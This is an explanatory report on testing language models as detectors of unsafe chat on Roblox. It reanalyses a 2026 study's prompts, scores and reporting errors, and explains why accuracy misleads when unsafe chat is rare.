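# Evaluating language models as detectors of unsafe chat on youth gaming platforms

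## What is being classified, and how is a classifier scored?

Chat moderation means sorting users' messages into those that a platform will show and those that it will block, review or report. On a platform with many young users, the decision depends on whether a message or conversation could harm a minor. Human moderators can read only a small fraction of the messages, so platforms leave most of the work to software, which now includes language models. These are programs that learn the patterns of language from very large amounts of text and can then follow written instructions. Researchers test a model on chat that people have already labelled safe or unsafe, and count how often its labels match the human ones, which serve as the ground truth.

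### Chat on a youth gaming platform

Roblox, where players build games and play one another's, is the largest platform of this kind. *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%, but stock falls* (Takahashi, 2026) reported an average of 138 million daily users for the third quarter of 2026, up from 123 million the quarter before and down from 152 million a year earlier. Since January 2026 users have had to pass an age check before they can chat. By the end of that month, 45% of daily users had completed one. Of these, 35% were under 13, 38% were 13 to 17 and 27% were adults, according to Roblox's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026). Most daily users are therefore probably minors, though the split may differ among those who had not completed a check.

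The message count is older. Roblox (2025) reported an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day from about 111 million users, or about 55 messages per user per day and 70,000 messages per second. Today's figure could be lower, since Roblox has acknowledged that the age checks initially reduced communication on the platform (Outlook Respawn, *Roblox Advances Safety Goals While Expanding AI Team*).

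The chat text is messy. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) compared language models on chat from four popular games, where a server holds at most 15 to 48 players, depending on the game. All players' messages appear in one shared window in order of arrival, so several conversations can interleave, and a reply may appear many lines below the question it answers. Many of the writers are children, and their messages are full of misspellings, acronyms and jargon. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some of the slang too, which matters because models are scored against labels that people supply.

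A filter also processes the chat before anyone reads it. Roblox's software checks each message within milliseconds and replaces what it blocks with hash marks. Of the roughly two million lines that Kaushik and Hasan recorded in 2024 and 2025, 88,273 (4.3%) had at least some text masked this way. Newer chat will look a little different, because Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) announced that the filter would start to rephrase profanity instead of masking it. Outside researchers collect chat after this filtering, so any unsafe text they can still read is text that the platform's own system failed to stop. A model that does poorly on filtered chat might do better on raw chat, which still contains the obvious cases.

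### What counts as unsafe

Four kinds of unsafe chat recur in the research. Grooming is the gradual building of trust with a child in order to exploit them, and that purpose distinguishes it more than any particular vocabulary does. Harassment consists of insults, intimidation or ridicule that one user aims at another person or a group. Sexual content is unsafe because of its subject, whether it is a proposition, a joke or suggestive role-play. A request for personally identifiable information (PII), such as an address or an account name, may sound friendly, but it is dangerous because the answer can let a stranger identify the child or contact them somewhere with less supervision.

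Kaushik and Hasan also count threats, hate speech, talk of self-harm and profanity as unsafe. A single conversation can fall into several categories at once, such as grooming, sexual content and requests for PII. A binary test puts all the categories into one unsafe class.

Grooming is the hardest of these to find in a single message. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory that divides a predator's approach into stages. The approach begins with an exchange of personal details, which the researchers label as not risky because the same lines occur in ordinary conversation. Sexual topics and attempts to arrange contact come later, and even then few lines are risky.

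In their test data, the 69 grooming chats averaged 2,050 turns, against 36 for the 11,733 normal ones. The gap is partly an artefact, because the corpus splits normal chats when the topic shifts or the exchange passes 25 minutes, and some very long grooming chats raise the grooming average. Still, the 50-line block that Kaushik and Hasan call a conversation would cover about a fortieth of the average grooming chat. In a shared game window it would cover less, because other players' lines would take up part of the block.

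Roblox's Sentinel system, which the company released as open-source software in 2025, tracks each user's chat over time. It scores each message by comparing it with a store of benign chat and a store of chat that moderators removed for endangering children. A few worrying messages among hundreds of harmless ones would barely change a user's average score, so Sentinel measures skewness, meaning how far a few high scores stretch the distribution to one side. It sends a case to a human analyst only when there is a continuing pattern of suspicious messages.

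Most research detectors have given each whole chat a single label, grooming or not. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) points out that this helps little with prevention, since the chat may be over by the time the detector labels it. Models have also given some high-risk chats much lower risk scores because the meaning was implicit or coded, according to *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025).

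### Turning a language model into a classifier

The quickest way to use a general-purpose language model as a classifier is to prompt it to produce a label. In the traditional pipeline, a platform turns its written policy into guidelines, annotators use the guidelines to label thousands of examples, and engineers train a model on those examples. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter process in which the policy itself goes into the model's instructions, next to the text to be judged.

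Kaushik and Hasan's prompt is typical. It assigns the model the role of content safety classifier, defines four labels ranging from "Absolutely UNSAFE" to "Absolutely SAFE", and specifies a fixed answer format. Such a prompt is zero-shot on its own and few-shot if it includes a handful of labelled examples. Neither approach changes the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training. Because the final test has only two classes, the researchers also need a rule for which of the four labels count as unsafe. That rule fixes the operating point, or how readily the classifier flags chat as unsafe, and a different rule would produce different scores from the same model outputs.

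Prompting lets a moderator change the policy by editing a sentence, but the classifier's decisions then depend on its wording. A large labelled dataset tends to compensate for occasional misunderstandings, as Palla and colleagues observe, but a prompt does not. *Case as Judge* (2026) reports that small changes of wording can reverse the decision on identical content, and *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that prompting is not stable enough to rely on alone.

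A guard model is a language model whose developers have already trained it to label text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, from Meta, set the pattern. Its first version was a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) that Meta trained further for this one task, and the series outputs a verdict together with the categories that the text violates, as *ExpGuard* (2026) recounts. A more recent design, in *Shieldstral* (2026), has 3 billion parameters and reduces moderation to a yes-or-no question about a stated policy. The model computes a raw score *z* for each of the two possible answers, and a formula converts the pair into a safety score *s* between 0 and 1:

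*s* = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no))

Equal raw scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point for "yes" gives about 0.73. If "yes" means unsafe, the classifier flags the text when *s* reaches the threshold of 0.5. An operator who cared more about missing unsafe text than about false alarms could lower that threshold without retraining the model. Other developers build this choice into the model. Aegis-Guard, which *ExpGuard* also describes, has a "Defensive" version that treats borderline content as unsafe and a "Permissive" version that treats it as safe.

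Developers have designed guard models mainly to check what people type to an AI system and what the system replies. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes this use. Game chat, where a dozen children may talk over one another, is a different kind of text, so a high score on a guard-model benchmark is weak evidence of how well the model would classify it.

The remaining option is to fine-tune a small pretrained model, which means adjusting its weights on labelled chat. An and colleagues did this with three versions of BERT, a compact model from 2018, as a baseline for their own method. Each version classified a sliding window of 50 messages, and the system flagged the whole chat once more than five of the last ten windows were classified as grooming. Fine-tuning needs examples, and examples of grooming are scarce. The training set held 77 full-length grooming chats.

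Small models are faster, which matters a great deal at 70,000 messages a second. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) found that a model with 0.3 billion parameters could approach the accuracy of much larger guard models with a fraction of the computing power. Roblox's text filter combines hand-written rules, small specialised models that learned from a larger one, and very large models. The very large models receive only the cases on which the small ones are uncertain because, according to Roblox, the largest models are too slow to work in real time. The large prompted models that researchers usually test are therefore more likely to be used for a second check or for auditing stored chat than as the first filter.

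### Counting right and wrong answers

However it works inside, a binary classifier can do only four things with a conversation. It can catch an unsafe one or miss it, and it can wrongly flag a safe one or let it pass. The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix. Take an invented set of 100 conversations, 10 of them unsafe, and a model that flags 25:

| | Model flags | Model passes | Total |
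|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 7 (unsafe caught) | 3 (unsafe missed) | 10 |
| Truly safe | 18 (safe flagged) | 72 (safe passed) | 90 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Statisticians call the four cells true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. "Positive" means only that the model flagged the conversation. The basic measures are all fractions computed from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the invented set |
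|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (unsafe caught + unsafe missed) / all | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| Accuracy | (unsafe caught + safe passed) / all | 79 / 100 = 79% |
| Precision | unsafe caught / (unsafe caught + safe flagged) | 7 / 25 = 28% |
| Recall | unsafe caught / (unsafe caught + unsafe missed) | 7 / 10 = 70% |
| False-positive rate | safe flagged / (safe flagged + safe passed) | 18 / 90 = 20% |

Recall matters most to the children in the unsafe conversations, since this model misses three of the ten. Precision matters to the moderators, who would review 25 flagged conversations, 18 of them harmless. Accuracy counts all correct answers equally, and 72 of the 79 here are for safe conversations that the model did not flag.

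Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the 18 safe conversations that the model wrongly flagged. Those 18 are 20% of the 90 safe conversations, which is the false-positive rate. They are also 72% of the model's 25 flags, so its precision is only 28%. The 20% and 72% figures differ because safe conversations outnumber unsafe ones nine to one, and the gap would widen if unsafe conversations were rarer.

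If the operator lowers the threshold, the same model might catch 9 of the 10 unsafe conversations but flag 36 of the 90 safe ones. Recall rises to 90%, but the false-positive rate doubles to 40%, precision falls to 20% and accuracy drops to 63%. Only the threshold has changed, so a recall figure means little without a measure of the false alarms at the same threshold. Combined metrics such as F1, which merges precision and recall into one number, are attempts to account for this trade-off.

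The definitions also help in reading what platforms publish. In July 2025 Roblox reported that the newest version of its voice chat classifier had 92% higher recall than the first version, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the increase is relative, recall could have risen from 25% to 48%, in which case the new version would miss about half of all violations, or from 50% to 96%, in which case it would miss only 4%.

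The same post reported that as little as 0.01% of content was detected as violating any policy, counting text, voice, audio and images together. This flagged share can be higher or lower than the prevalence of violations, because it leaves out violations the system missed and includes safe items it flagged by mistake. In the invented set, the model flags 25% of conversations, while the prevalence is 10%.

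## How did the 2026 study of Roblox chat compare language models?

Kaushik and Hasan compared four language models as part of a study of what kinds of unsafe chat get past Roblox's filter and how users get around it. They had far more messages than they could read, so they labelled a sample by hand, tested the models on it, and ran the best one over the rest of the chat to find conversations worth reading. The comparison is in an appendix, but it is valuable because the test chat came from live games. To the researchers' knowledge, earlier studies of chat platforms had relied on messages gathered from volunteers.

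### Recording the chat

Roblox gives outside researchers no interface for collecting messages, and chat disappears from the screen after a while, so the researchers recorded it on video. They joined public servers of four games (Brookhaven RP, Adopt Me!, Royal High and Berry Avenue RP), each in two age settings, 9+ and 13+. A script controlled the mouse and keyboard and reconnected every hour, which moved the recording from server to server.

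Software then turned the video into text. It discarded near-identical frames, cropped the rest to the chat window and ran text recognition on six versions of each image. If the recognition confidence was not above 95% for any version, the software removed the moving game background and tried again. If that also failed, it read the window line by line and accepted a lower confidence. Because one message appears in many frames, the software then deleted lines that were more than 85% similar to another line. This could also delete a message that a player sent twice, and repetition is sometimes part of harassment.

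To check the procedure, the researchers transcribed two hours of video by hand, which gave 10,731 messages. The software recovered 91.76% of them, and the recovered lines were on average 97.44% similar to the hand-typed ones. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers had used the same two hours to choose the settings for removing the background. The messages the software missed could include the ones that made a conversation unsafe.

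| Game | Users | Lines | Lines with masked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven RP | 46,425 | 900,881 | 37,550 |
| Berry Avenue RP | 25,290 | 504,891 | 31,986 |
| Royal High | 16,686 | 333,981 | 13,231 |
| Adopt Me! | 16,813 | 201,252 | 5,956 |
| Total as published | 105,214 | 2,040,839 | 88,273 |

The published totals do not quite match the sums of their rows. The four games add up to 1,941,005 lines, which is 99,834 fewer than the published total. The hand-labelled sample is almost exactly that size, so the total probably counts the sample twice. The masked lines add up to 88,723, but the published total for them seems to have two digits swapped.

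The recording time is also uncertain. Kaushik and Hasan report 336 hours, but they also describe recording for seven continuous days in each of the eight combinations of game and age setting, which would total 1,344 hours. The hand-transcribed video contained about 5,400 messages an hour. At that rate, recording the whole corpus would take 360 to 380 hours, so 336 is much more plausible than 1,344.

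All of this chat had already passed through Roblox's filter. According to Roblox's *safety tools* page, the filter blocks discriminatory speech, bullying, violence, sexual content, personal information and invitations to move the chat elsewhere when it detects them.

The recordings predate Roblox's worldwide age checks of January 2026. Since then, Roblox has restricted chat to users of similar ages, except for confirmed "Trusted Connections", so contact between adults and young children may have been more common in the recorded chat than it is now.

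### The labelled test set

The researchers split the chat into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each. They wanted blocks long enough to show how an exchange developed but short enough for a person to review. They also kept the blocks short because language models tend to make less use of information in the middle of a long text.

Kaushik and Hasan drew 2,000 of these conversations at random across the games and age settings, about 100,000 lines in total. Two annotators labelled the conversations. Both knew the common signs of grooming and harassment from coursework, moderation research and their own use of similar platforms. They settled disagreements by discussion, but Kaushik and Hasan do not report how often the annotators disagreed, so the reliability of the labels is uncertain.

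The annotators set aside 33 conversations that were not in English and labeled 1,680 of the rest safe and 287 (14.6%) unsafe. The unsafe share of conversations will usually be much higher than the unsafe share of messages, since one or two bad lines can make a 50-line conversation unsafe.

Many of the people in the recordings were minors, and none had agreed to take part. The researchers' university ethics board approved the study after a full review. Kaushik and Hasan argue that announcing the recording would have changed what users wrote. They also point out that when earlier researchers asked for consent in chatrooms, users banned them or mostly did not agree.

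Instead of relying on consent, the researchers limited the risk to users. They replaced usernames with numbered pseudonyms and redacted personal information before the analysis. They keep the raw data on an offline, password-protected drive. They ran every model on local computers to avoid sending children's messages to a cloud provider. For the same reason, they have not released the chat and publish only aggregate results and short, edited excerpts.

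These are reasonable precautions, but they limit what the comparison can show. The researchers could test only models whose weights they could download, which excluded the leading commercial ones. Nobody else can check the labels or try a newer model on the same conversations. The redaction may also have affected the test. Placeholders replace account names in the published excerpts, and they might make a disclosure easier for a model to spot than the original text would.

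### Four models and one prompt

Mistral 7B is the oldest and smallest of the four models, with 7 billion parameters. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) report that it outperformed a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on every benchmark they used. Phi-4, from Microsoft, has 14 billion parameters. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) attribute its strong performance for its size largely to the quality of its training data, much of it synthetic.

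Kaushik and Hasan refer to one of their models only as "Llama4", the name of a family of models that Meta announced in April 2025. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists two released versions, Scout with 109 billion parameters and Maverick with 400 billion. Which version they used could matter, since Maverick scored 69.8% on a test of graduate-level science questions and Scout scored 57.2%. *The Llama 4 Herd* recommends that researchers name the specific version when they report results.

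The fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, or piece of text, it processes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a university laboratory could run it. It generates written reasoning before its answer, and the user can set the level of reasoning to low, medium or high.

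The setting sometimes makes a large difference. On a mathematics competition, OpenAI measured 56.3% accuracy at the low setting and 95.8% at the high one. The gap was smaller on a broad test of knowledge, with 85.9% at the low setting and 90.0% at the high one. Kaushik and Hasan do not report which setting they used, so it is unclear whether gpt-oss-120b could have done better on the same chat. The newest of the four models, gpt-oss-120b, dates from August 2025, so the scores may not be a good guide to current models.

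Each model received one conversation at a time with the same instructions. The prompt defined four labels, and the researchers then reduced them to two classes for scoring:

| Label | Main contents, according to the prompt | Class in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely UNSAFE | Sexual content, flirting, grooming, attempts to move to another platform, threats, harassment, hate speech, encouragement of self-harm or drug use, mild profanity | Unsafe |
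| Possibly UNSAFE | Mild flirting without clear sexual intent, suspicious requests for personal details, hints of grooming | Unsafe |
| Possibly SAFE | Compliments, a single personal question, short unclear phrases, casual jokes | Unsafe |
| Absolutely SAFE | Talk about the game, friendly banter, family role-play, ambiguous statements, garbled text, text that is not in English | Safe |

The prompt ended with general rules to focus on intent instead of isolated words and to call a conversation unsafe only if there was a clear risk. The model had to return a decision and a short reason.

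The researchers counted every answer except "Absolutely SAFE" as unsafe because they wanted to miss as little harmful chat as possible. The third row shows a drawback of this rule. A model that follows the prompt perfectly will label a casual joke "Possibly SAFE", which the rule counts as unsafe. If the annotators had called the conversation safe, that answer becomes a false alarm. Some of the low precision in the results must come from this rule, though the published scores do not show how much.

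The definitions also overlap. Mild flirting appears under both unsafe labels, which is harmless here because both count as unsafe. The overlap between "short unclear phrases", labeled "Possibly SAFE", and "ambiguous statements", labeled "Absolutely SAFE", matters more because those two labels fall in different classes. Mild profanity gets the strongest unsafe label even without a harmful context, which is hard to reconcile with the rule about intent. The prompt also lists talk about being gay or lesbian as sexual content, so a model that followed it literally would flag a player for mentioning their orientation. If the annotators applied a more sensible standard, the prompt would have caused errors that better wording could avoid.

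The researchers tested each model with this prompt alone (zero-shot) and again with examples added (few-shot). To choose the examples, they compared the models' answers with the human labels and looked for repeated mistakes. For instance, models had missed grooming that took the form of building trust. The researchers then added short extracts from conversations that models had missed, wrongly flagged or classified correctly. These extracts came from the labelled set itself, so the few-shot scores may be somewhat too high.

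### The results

The table gives all eight runs, in per cent.

| Model | Prompting | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Zero-shot | 69.48 | 26.09 | 73.46 | 38.51 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Few-shot | 74.04 | 31.93 | 71.43 | 44.13 |
| Mistral 7B | Zero-shot | 66.23 | 20.34 | 46.34 | 28.27 |
| Mistral 7B | Few-shot | 43.87 | 18.63 | 86.41 | 30.66 |
| Llama 4 | Zero-shot | 41.22 | 17.26 | 81.53 | 28.48 |
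| Llama 4 | Few-shot | 64.88 | 22.59 | 59.58 | 32.76 |
| Phi-4 | Zero-shot | 79.40 | 32.12 | 40.07 | 35.66 |
| Phi-4 | Few-shot | 80.69 | 35.48 | 42.16 | 38.54 |

Phi-4 with examples had the highest accuracy and precision, but it missed more than half of the unsafe conversations. Mistral 7B with examples had the highest recall because it flagged about two thirds of all conversations, but fewer than one in five of its flags were correct.

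Kaushik and Hasan chose gpt-oss-120b with examples, which had the highest F1 and, in their view, the best balance between accuracy and recall. It caught 205 of the 287 unsafe conversations, but about two-thirds of its flags were false alarms. Without examples, the model had slightly higher recall but almost six points lower precision.

The examples raised Mistral 7B's recall by 40 percentage points but lowered Llama 4's by 22, so it is risky to treat any of these scores as a fixed property of the model.

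### How the researchers used the chosen model

Kaushik and Hasan took the idea of filtering before human review from *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content using Large Language Models* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024). In that design, which the Google researchers call pre-filtering, a model removes content that is probably harmless so that people can review the rest. The model must first reach a minimum recall because nobody reviews what it removes. In a pilot on a live review queue at Google, Thomas and colleagues reached 95.1% recall while automating decisions on 41.5% of the queue.

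The Roblox figure of 71.43% is far below that. The two are not directly comparable, because Google's raters were applying established policies and the Roblox models had to read blocks of filtered game chat. But Kaushik and Hasan also chose their model differently, by F1 and without a minimum recall. Only Mistral 7B with examples and Llama 4 without them would have met a minimum of 80%. Either would have sent about two thirds of the conversations to human reviewers, so neither would have filtered out much.

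The researchers ran gpt-oss-120b over the rest of the corpus, with these results:

| Label | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely UNSAFE | 5,208 | 14.1% |
| Possibly UNSAFE and Possibly SAFE together | 6,815 | 18.5% |
| Absolutely SAFE | 24,834 | 67.4% |
| Total | 36,857 | 100% |

The two middle labels share a row because the published table prints "Possibly SAFE" twice, once with 5,734 conversations and once with 1,081. The total is 1,999 short of the 38,856 conversations in the corpus. The labelled sample has 2,000 conversations, so the researchers probably left it out of this run.

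The rule used in the test would count the first two rows as unsafe, a total of 12,023 conversations. To keep the work manageable, the researchers passed only the 5,208 "Absolutely UNSAFE" conversations to the next stage. This rule is stricter than the one they tested, so the recall of 71.43% does not apply to it. Its recall can only be equal or lower, and the study does not report it.

The researchers next sorted the 5,208 conversations into categories, such as grooming or profanity, using keywords in the reasons the model gave. They then read conversations from each category, spread across the games and age settings, until five rounds in a row turned up no new pattern. They judged 322 of the 440 conversations they read, or 73%, to be truly unsafe.

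That is more than double the precision of 31.93% in the test. The comparison is rough, because the reviewers knew the model had flagged every conversation they read, and they sampled by category instead of purely at random. Still, it suggests that many of the false alarms in the test came from the two middle labels. If so, a stricter label rule might have produced a much better classifier from the same model outputs.

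The second part of the study, which did not depend on the model, examined how users get around the filter. The researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose chat Roblox had already masked.

Kaushik and Hasan describe their findings as a lower bound on unsafe chat because the model missed more than a quarter of the unsafe conversations in the test, and because they stopped reading once new patterns stopped appearing. This is right for the conversations that people confirmed as unsafe, but not necessarily for the model's own counts, which include false alarms as well as leaving out missed conversations. The 12,023 conversations outside "Absolutely SAFE" are about a third of the total, more than twice the prevalence that the annotators found.

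The researchers never removed the false alarms from the total for each category. They say that low precision only gave them more to read, but that is true only of the examples they checked by hand.

The hand-labelled sample is the better source for how common unsafe chat was in these games, because it was random and did not depend on a model. Its prevalence of 14.6% would mean about 5,400 unsafe conversations among the 36,857.

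### Figures that disagree

The study reports some of its main numbers inconsistently. The chosen model's precision is 31.93% in the results table but 31.39% in two places in the text. Only 31.93% produces the published F1 of 44.13%, so 31.39% is probably a typing error. The model's recall is 71.43% in the table but 72.4% in the discussion. The table's figure matches 205 of 287 conversations, while no whole number of conversations out of 287 gives 72.4%.

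A more misleading slip is in the introduction, where Kaushik and Hasan write that the model identified 7,254 unsafe conversations. It identified 5,208 separate conversations. The 7,254 figure is the total printed under the category counts, which actually add up to 6,780. Even the correct sum counts some conversations more than once, because a conversation that involves both grooming and sexual content appears in two categories, as Kaushik and Hasan explain later.

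The size of the test set is also slightly unclear. There should be 1,967 English conversations, but six of the eight accuracy figures are possible only if the researchers scored 1,999. Most likely, nearly all of the non-English conversations stayed in the test and counted as safe. The researchers prompted models to label such text safe, so these conversations would have been easy to classify correctly. Including them would have raised the chosen model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point and left its recall unchanged.

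## Why can the more accurate model be the worse detector?

A program that labeled every conversation safe would have been correct on 1,680 of the 1,967 English conversations in the Roblox sample, an accuracy of 85.4%. The most accurate of the eight model runs, Phi-4 with examples, reached 80.69%. Every language model in the study was therefore less accurate than this trivial baseline, which ignores the text and never detects an unsafe conversation.

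### Accuracy as a weighted average

A classifier can be right in two ways, by catching an unsafe conversation or by passing a safe one. Recall is its success rate on the unsafe conversations. Its success rate on the safe ones, here called the pass rate, is 1 minus the false-positive rate. Accuracy averages the two rates, and each rate counts in proportion to the size of its class:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × pass rate

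In the invented set of 100 conversations from the first section, this gives an accuracy of 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.79. Recall can contribute at most 10 percentage points to accuracy in this set.

The rarer the unsafe class, the less recall affects accuracy. At a prevalence of 1%, a model that goes from catching no unsafe messages to catching all of them gains one percentage point of accuracy. It would gain about as much by correctly passing 99% of safe messages instead of 98%.

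The always-safe rule has a recall of 0 and a pass rate of 1, so its accuracy is 1 minus the prevalence. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a constructed example with 10,000 cases, 100 of them positive. The rule that always answers "negative" is 99.0% accurate, while a screening model that catches 80 of the 100 positives and raises 495 false alarms is 94.9% accurate.

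Accuracy can also change with the prevalence of unsafe chat, even if the detector stays the same. With recall fixed at 80% and the pass rate for safe chat at 90%, Baygin and colleagues lowered the prevalence from 50% to 0.1%, and accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Comparing accuracy figures from two chat datasets is therefore risky unless unsafe chat is about equally common in both.

A model is more accurate than the always-safe rule only if more than half of its flags are correct, meaning its precision is above 50%. The rule flags nothing, so the two differ only where the model raises a flag. Each correct flag adds one right answer to the rule's total, and each false alarm removes one. The highest precision in the Roblox test was 35.48%, so none of the eight runs could have beaten the rule.

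The same arithmetic applies to a single conversation, where flagging raises expected accuracy only if the conversation is more likely unsafe than safe. A system tuned for accuracy would therefore not flag a conversation with a 40% chance of being grooming.

Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published tornado forecasts that were right 96.6% of the time. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*. Finley had predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms.

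Finley's forecasts were still useful, since a tornado followed 28% of his warnings and fewer than 1% of his forecasts of no tornado. Detectors, including the Roblox models, can be useful even when they are less accurate than the trivial baseline.

### Rebuilding the counts from the published scores

Kaushik and colleagues published percentages for each run of the Roblox test but no confusion matrices. The counts in this section are calculations from their reported figures. For gpt-oss-120b with examples, the steps are:

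1. **Unsafe caught and missed.** The recall was 71.43%, and 71.43% of 287 unsafe conversations is 205. The model missed the other 82.
2. **False alarms.** The precision was 31.93%, so the 205 catches were 31.93% of all flags. Dividing 205 by 0.3193 gives 642 flags, of which 437 were false alarms.
3. **Size of the test set.** The model made 82 + 437 = 519 errors. An accuracy of 74.04% means an error rate of 25.96%, and 519 divided by 0.2596 is about 1,999 conversations.
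4. **Safe passed.** Of the 1,999 conversations, 1,712 were safe. Subtracting the 437 false alarms leaves 1,275.

These counts give an accuracy of (205 + 1,275) / 1,999 = 74.04%, which matches the published figure. The total of 1,999 includes nearly all the non-English conversations. Including them raises the accuracy of the always-safe rule from 85.4% to 85.6%.

Only one set of counts fits the rounded scores, because one flag more or less would have changed the published precision to 31.88% or 31.98%. Coarser rounding can leave several sets possible. In an example by Baygin and colleagues with 100 positive and 900 negative cases, nine sets of counts fit the scores when they are given as proportions with two decimals, but only one fits when they have four.

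The table lists the results for all eight runs, with the two trivial baselines for comparison, in order of accuracy.

| Run | Accuracy (%) | Unsafe caught | Unsafe missed | Safe flagged | Safe passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call everything safe | 85.64 | 0 | 287 | 0 | 1,712 |
| Phi-4, few-shot | 80.69 | 121 | 166 | 220 | 1,492 |
| Phi-4, zero-shot | 79.40 | 115 | 172 | 243 | 1,469 |
| gpt-oss-120b, few-shot | 74.04 | 205 | 82 | 437 | 1,275 |
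| gpt-oss-120b, zero-shot | 69.48 | 191 | 69 | 541 | 1,198 |
| Mistral 7B, zero-shot | 66.23 | 133 | 154 | 521 | 1,191 |
| Llama 4, few-shot | 64.88 | 171 | 116 | 586 | 1,126 |
| Mistral 7B, few-shot | 43.87 | 248 | 39 | 1,083 | 629 |
| Llama 4, zero-shot | 41.22 | 234 | 53 | 1,122 | 590 |
| Flag everything | 14.36 | 287 | 0 | 1,712 | 0 |

The published recall for gpt-oss-120b without examples, 73.46%, doesn't fit a test with 287 unsafe conversations, since catching 210 would give 73.17% and catching 211 would give 73.52%. All four of the run's scores fit a test with 260 unsafe conversations among the 1,999, and the table uses those counts. The researchers may have scored this run against an earlier version of the labels. If so, the model's runs with and without examples were scored against different labels, and the small drop in recall when the researchers added examples may not be real.

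The other is Phi-4 without examples. Its precision, recall and F1 fit the counts in the table, but those counts give an accuracy of 79.24%, not the published 79.40%. The published figure would require a test of 2,015 conversations, more than the researchers sampled, so a typing error seems likely.

Fazekas and Kovács (2023) automated this kind of check in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. Their program searches for whole-number counts that reproduce every published score within rounding. If none exist, either a score or the assumed make-up of the test set must be wrong, though the program does not identify which.

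Papers often report too little for readers to check their results. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) tried to rebuild the confusion matrices behind 2,456 published results, but 823 of them, about a third, came with too little information. The four counts in a confusion matrix would take up less space in a paper than the scores that researchers derive from them.

### What the most accurate model missed

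In this test, accuracy mostly measured how rarely a model flagged conversations. Ranking the models from fewest flags to most gives almost the same order as the table. Phi-4 with examples flagged 341 conversations and came first among the models, while Llama 4 without examples flagged 1,356 and came last. Only one neighbouring pair, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral 7B without examples, is out of order.

With examples, gpt-oss-120b caught 84 more unsafe conversations than Phi-4 and raised 217 more false alarms. The weighted average shows what accuracy makes of this trade:

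| Model (few-shot) | Points from unsafe caught | Points from safe passed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 6.05 | 74.64 | 80.69 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.26 | 63.78 | 74.04 |

The extra catches raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 4.2 points and the extra false alarms lowered it by 10.9, leaving it 6.65 points behind Phi-4. A reviewer who used it instead of Phi-4 would have read about 2.6 additional harmless conversations for each additional unsafe one. This looks like a good trade for a platform that wants to find children at risk, but that depends on how serious each kind of error is.

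Of the conversations that Phi-4 labeled safe, 10% were unsafe, compared with 6% for gpt-oss-120b. For the always-safe rule, the share would have been 14.4%, which is the prevalence of unsafe conversations in the whole dataset. By this measure, both models were more useful than the rule, and gpt-oss-120b was more useful than Phi-4, although their accuracy scores did not show this.

Two models with nearly the same accuracy can behave quite differently. *Beyond Hate* (2026), a study of models that detect uncivil and intolerant speech, makes this point about both accuracy and F1. In the Roblox test, the accuracy of Mistral 7B without examples and Llama 4 with examples differed by only 1.35 points, but Llama 4 caught 171 unsafe conversations and Mistral 7B caught 133.

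The Roblox study was small, but the same kind of result has appeared elsewhere. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice at Meta between two classifiers that check AI systems' responses for safety violations. The test set had 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
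| A | 85% | 63 | 20 | 133 |
| B | 90% | 47 | 36 | 69 |

Accuracy favours B, which missed almost twice as many violations. Here too the always-safe rule would have beaten both, with 91.7%.

### When accuracy is still informative

Despite this, accuracy is still widely used. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and FAccT, which is about fairness and accountability. It was less common at the third, a healthcare conference, where rare conditions are a familiar problem.

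Accuracy works best when the two classes are about the same size, because recall and the pass rate then count equally and the always-safe rule scores only 50%. If half of the Roblox conversations had been unsafe and the models had kept the same recall and pass rate, gpt-oss-120b with examples would have scored 73.0% and Phi-4 64.7%, the reverse of the published order. But such a test set would contain far more unsafe chat than the games did, so gpt-oss-120b's precision would look more than twice as high as in the random sample.

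Collot and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much balance matters. They repeatedly chose one of three imaginary classifiers by its accuracy on a labelled set, then used it to rank AI models by how often the models broke a rule. On average, choosing by accuracy harmed the ranking more than twice as much when violations made up 0.5% to 5% of the labelled set as when they made up 30% to 70%.

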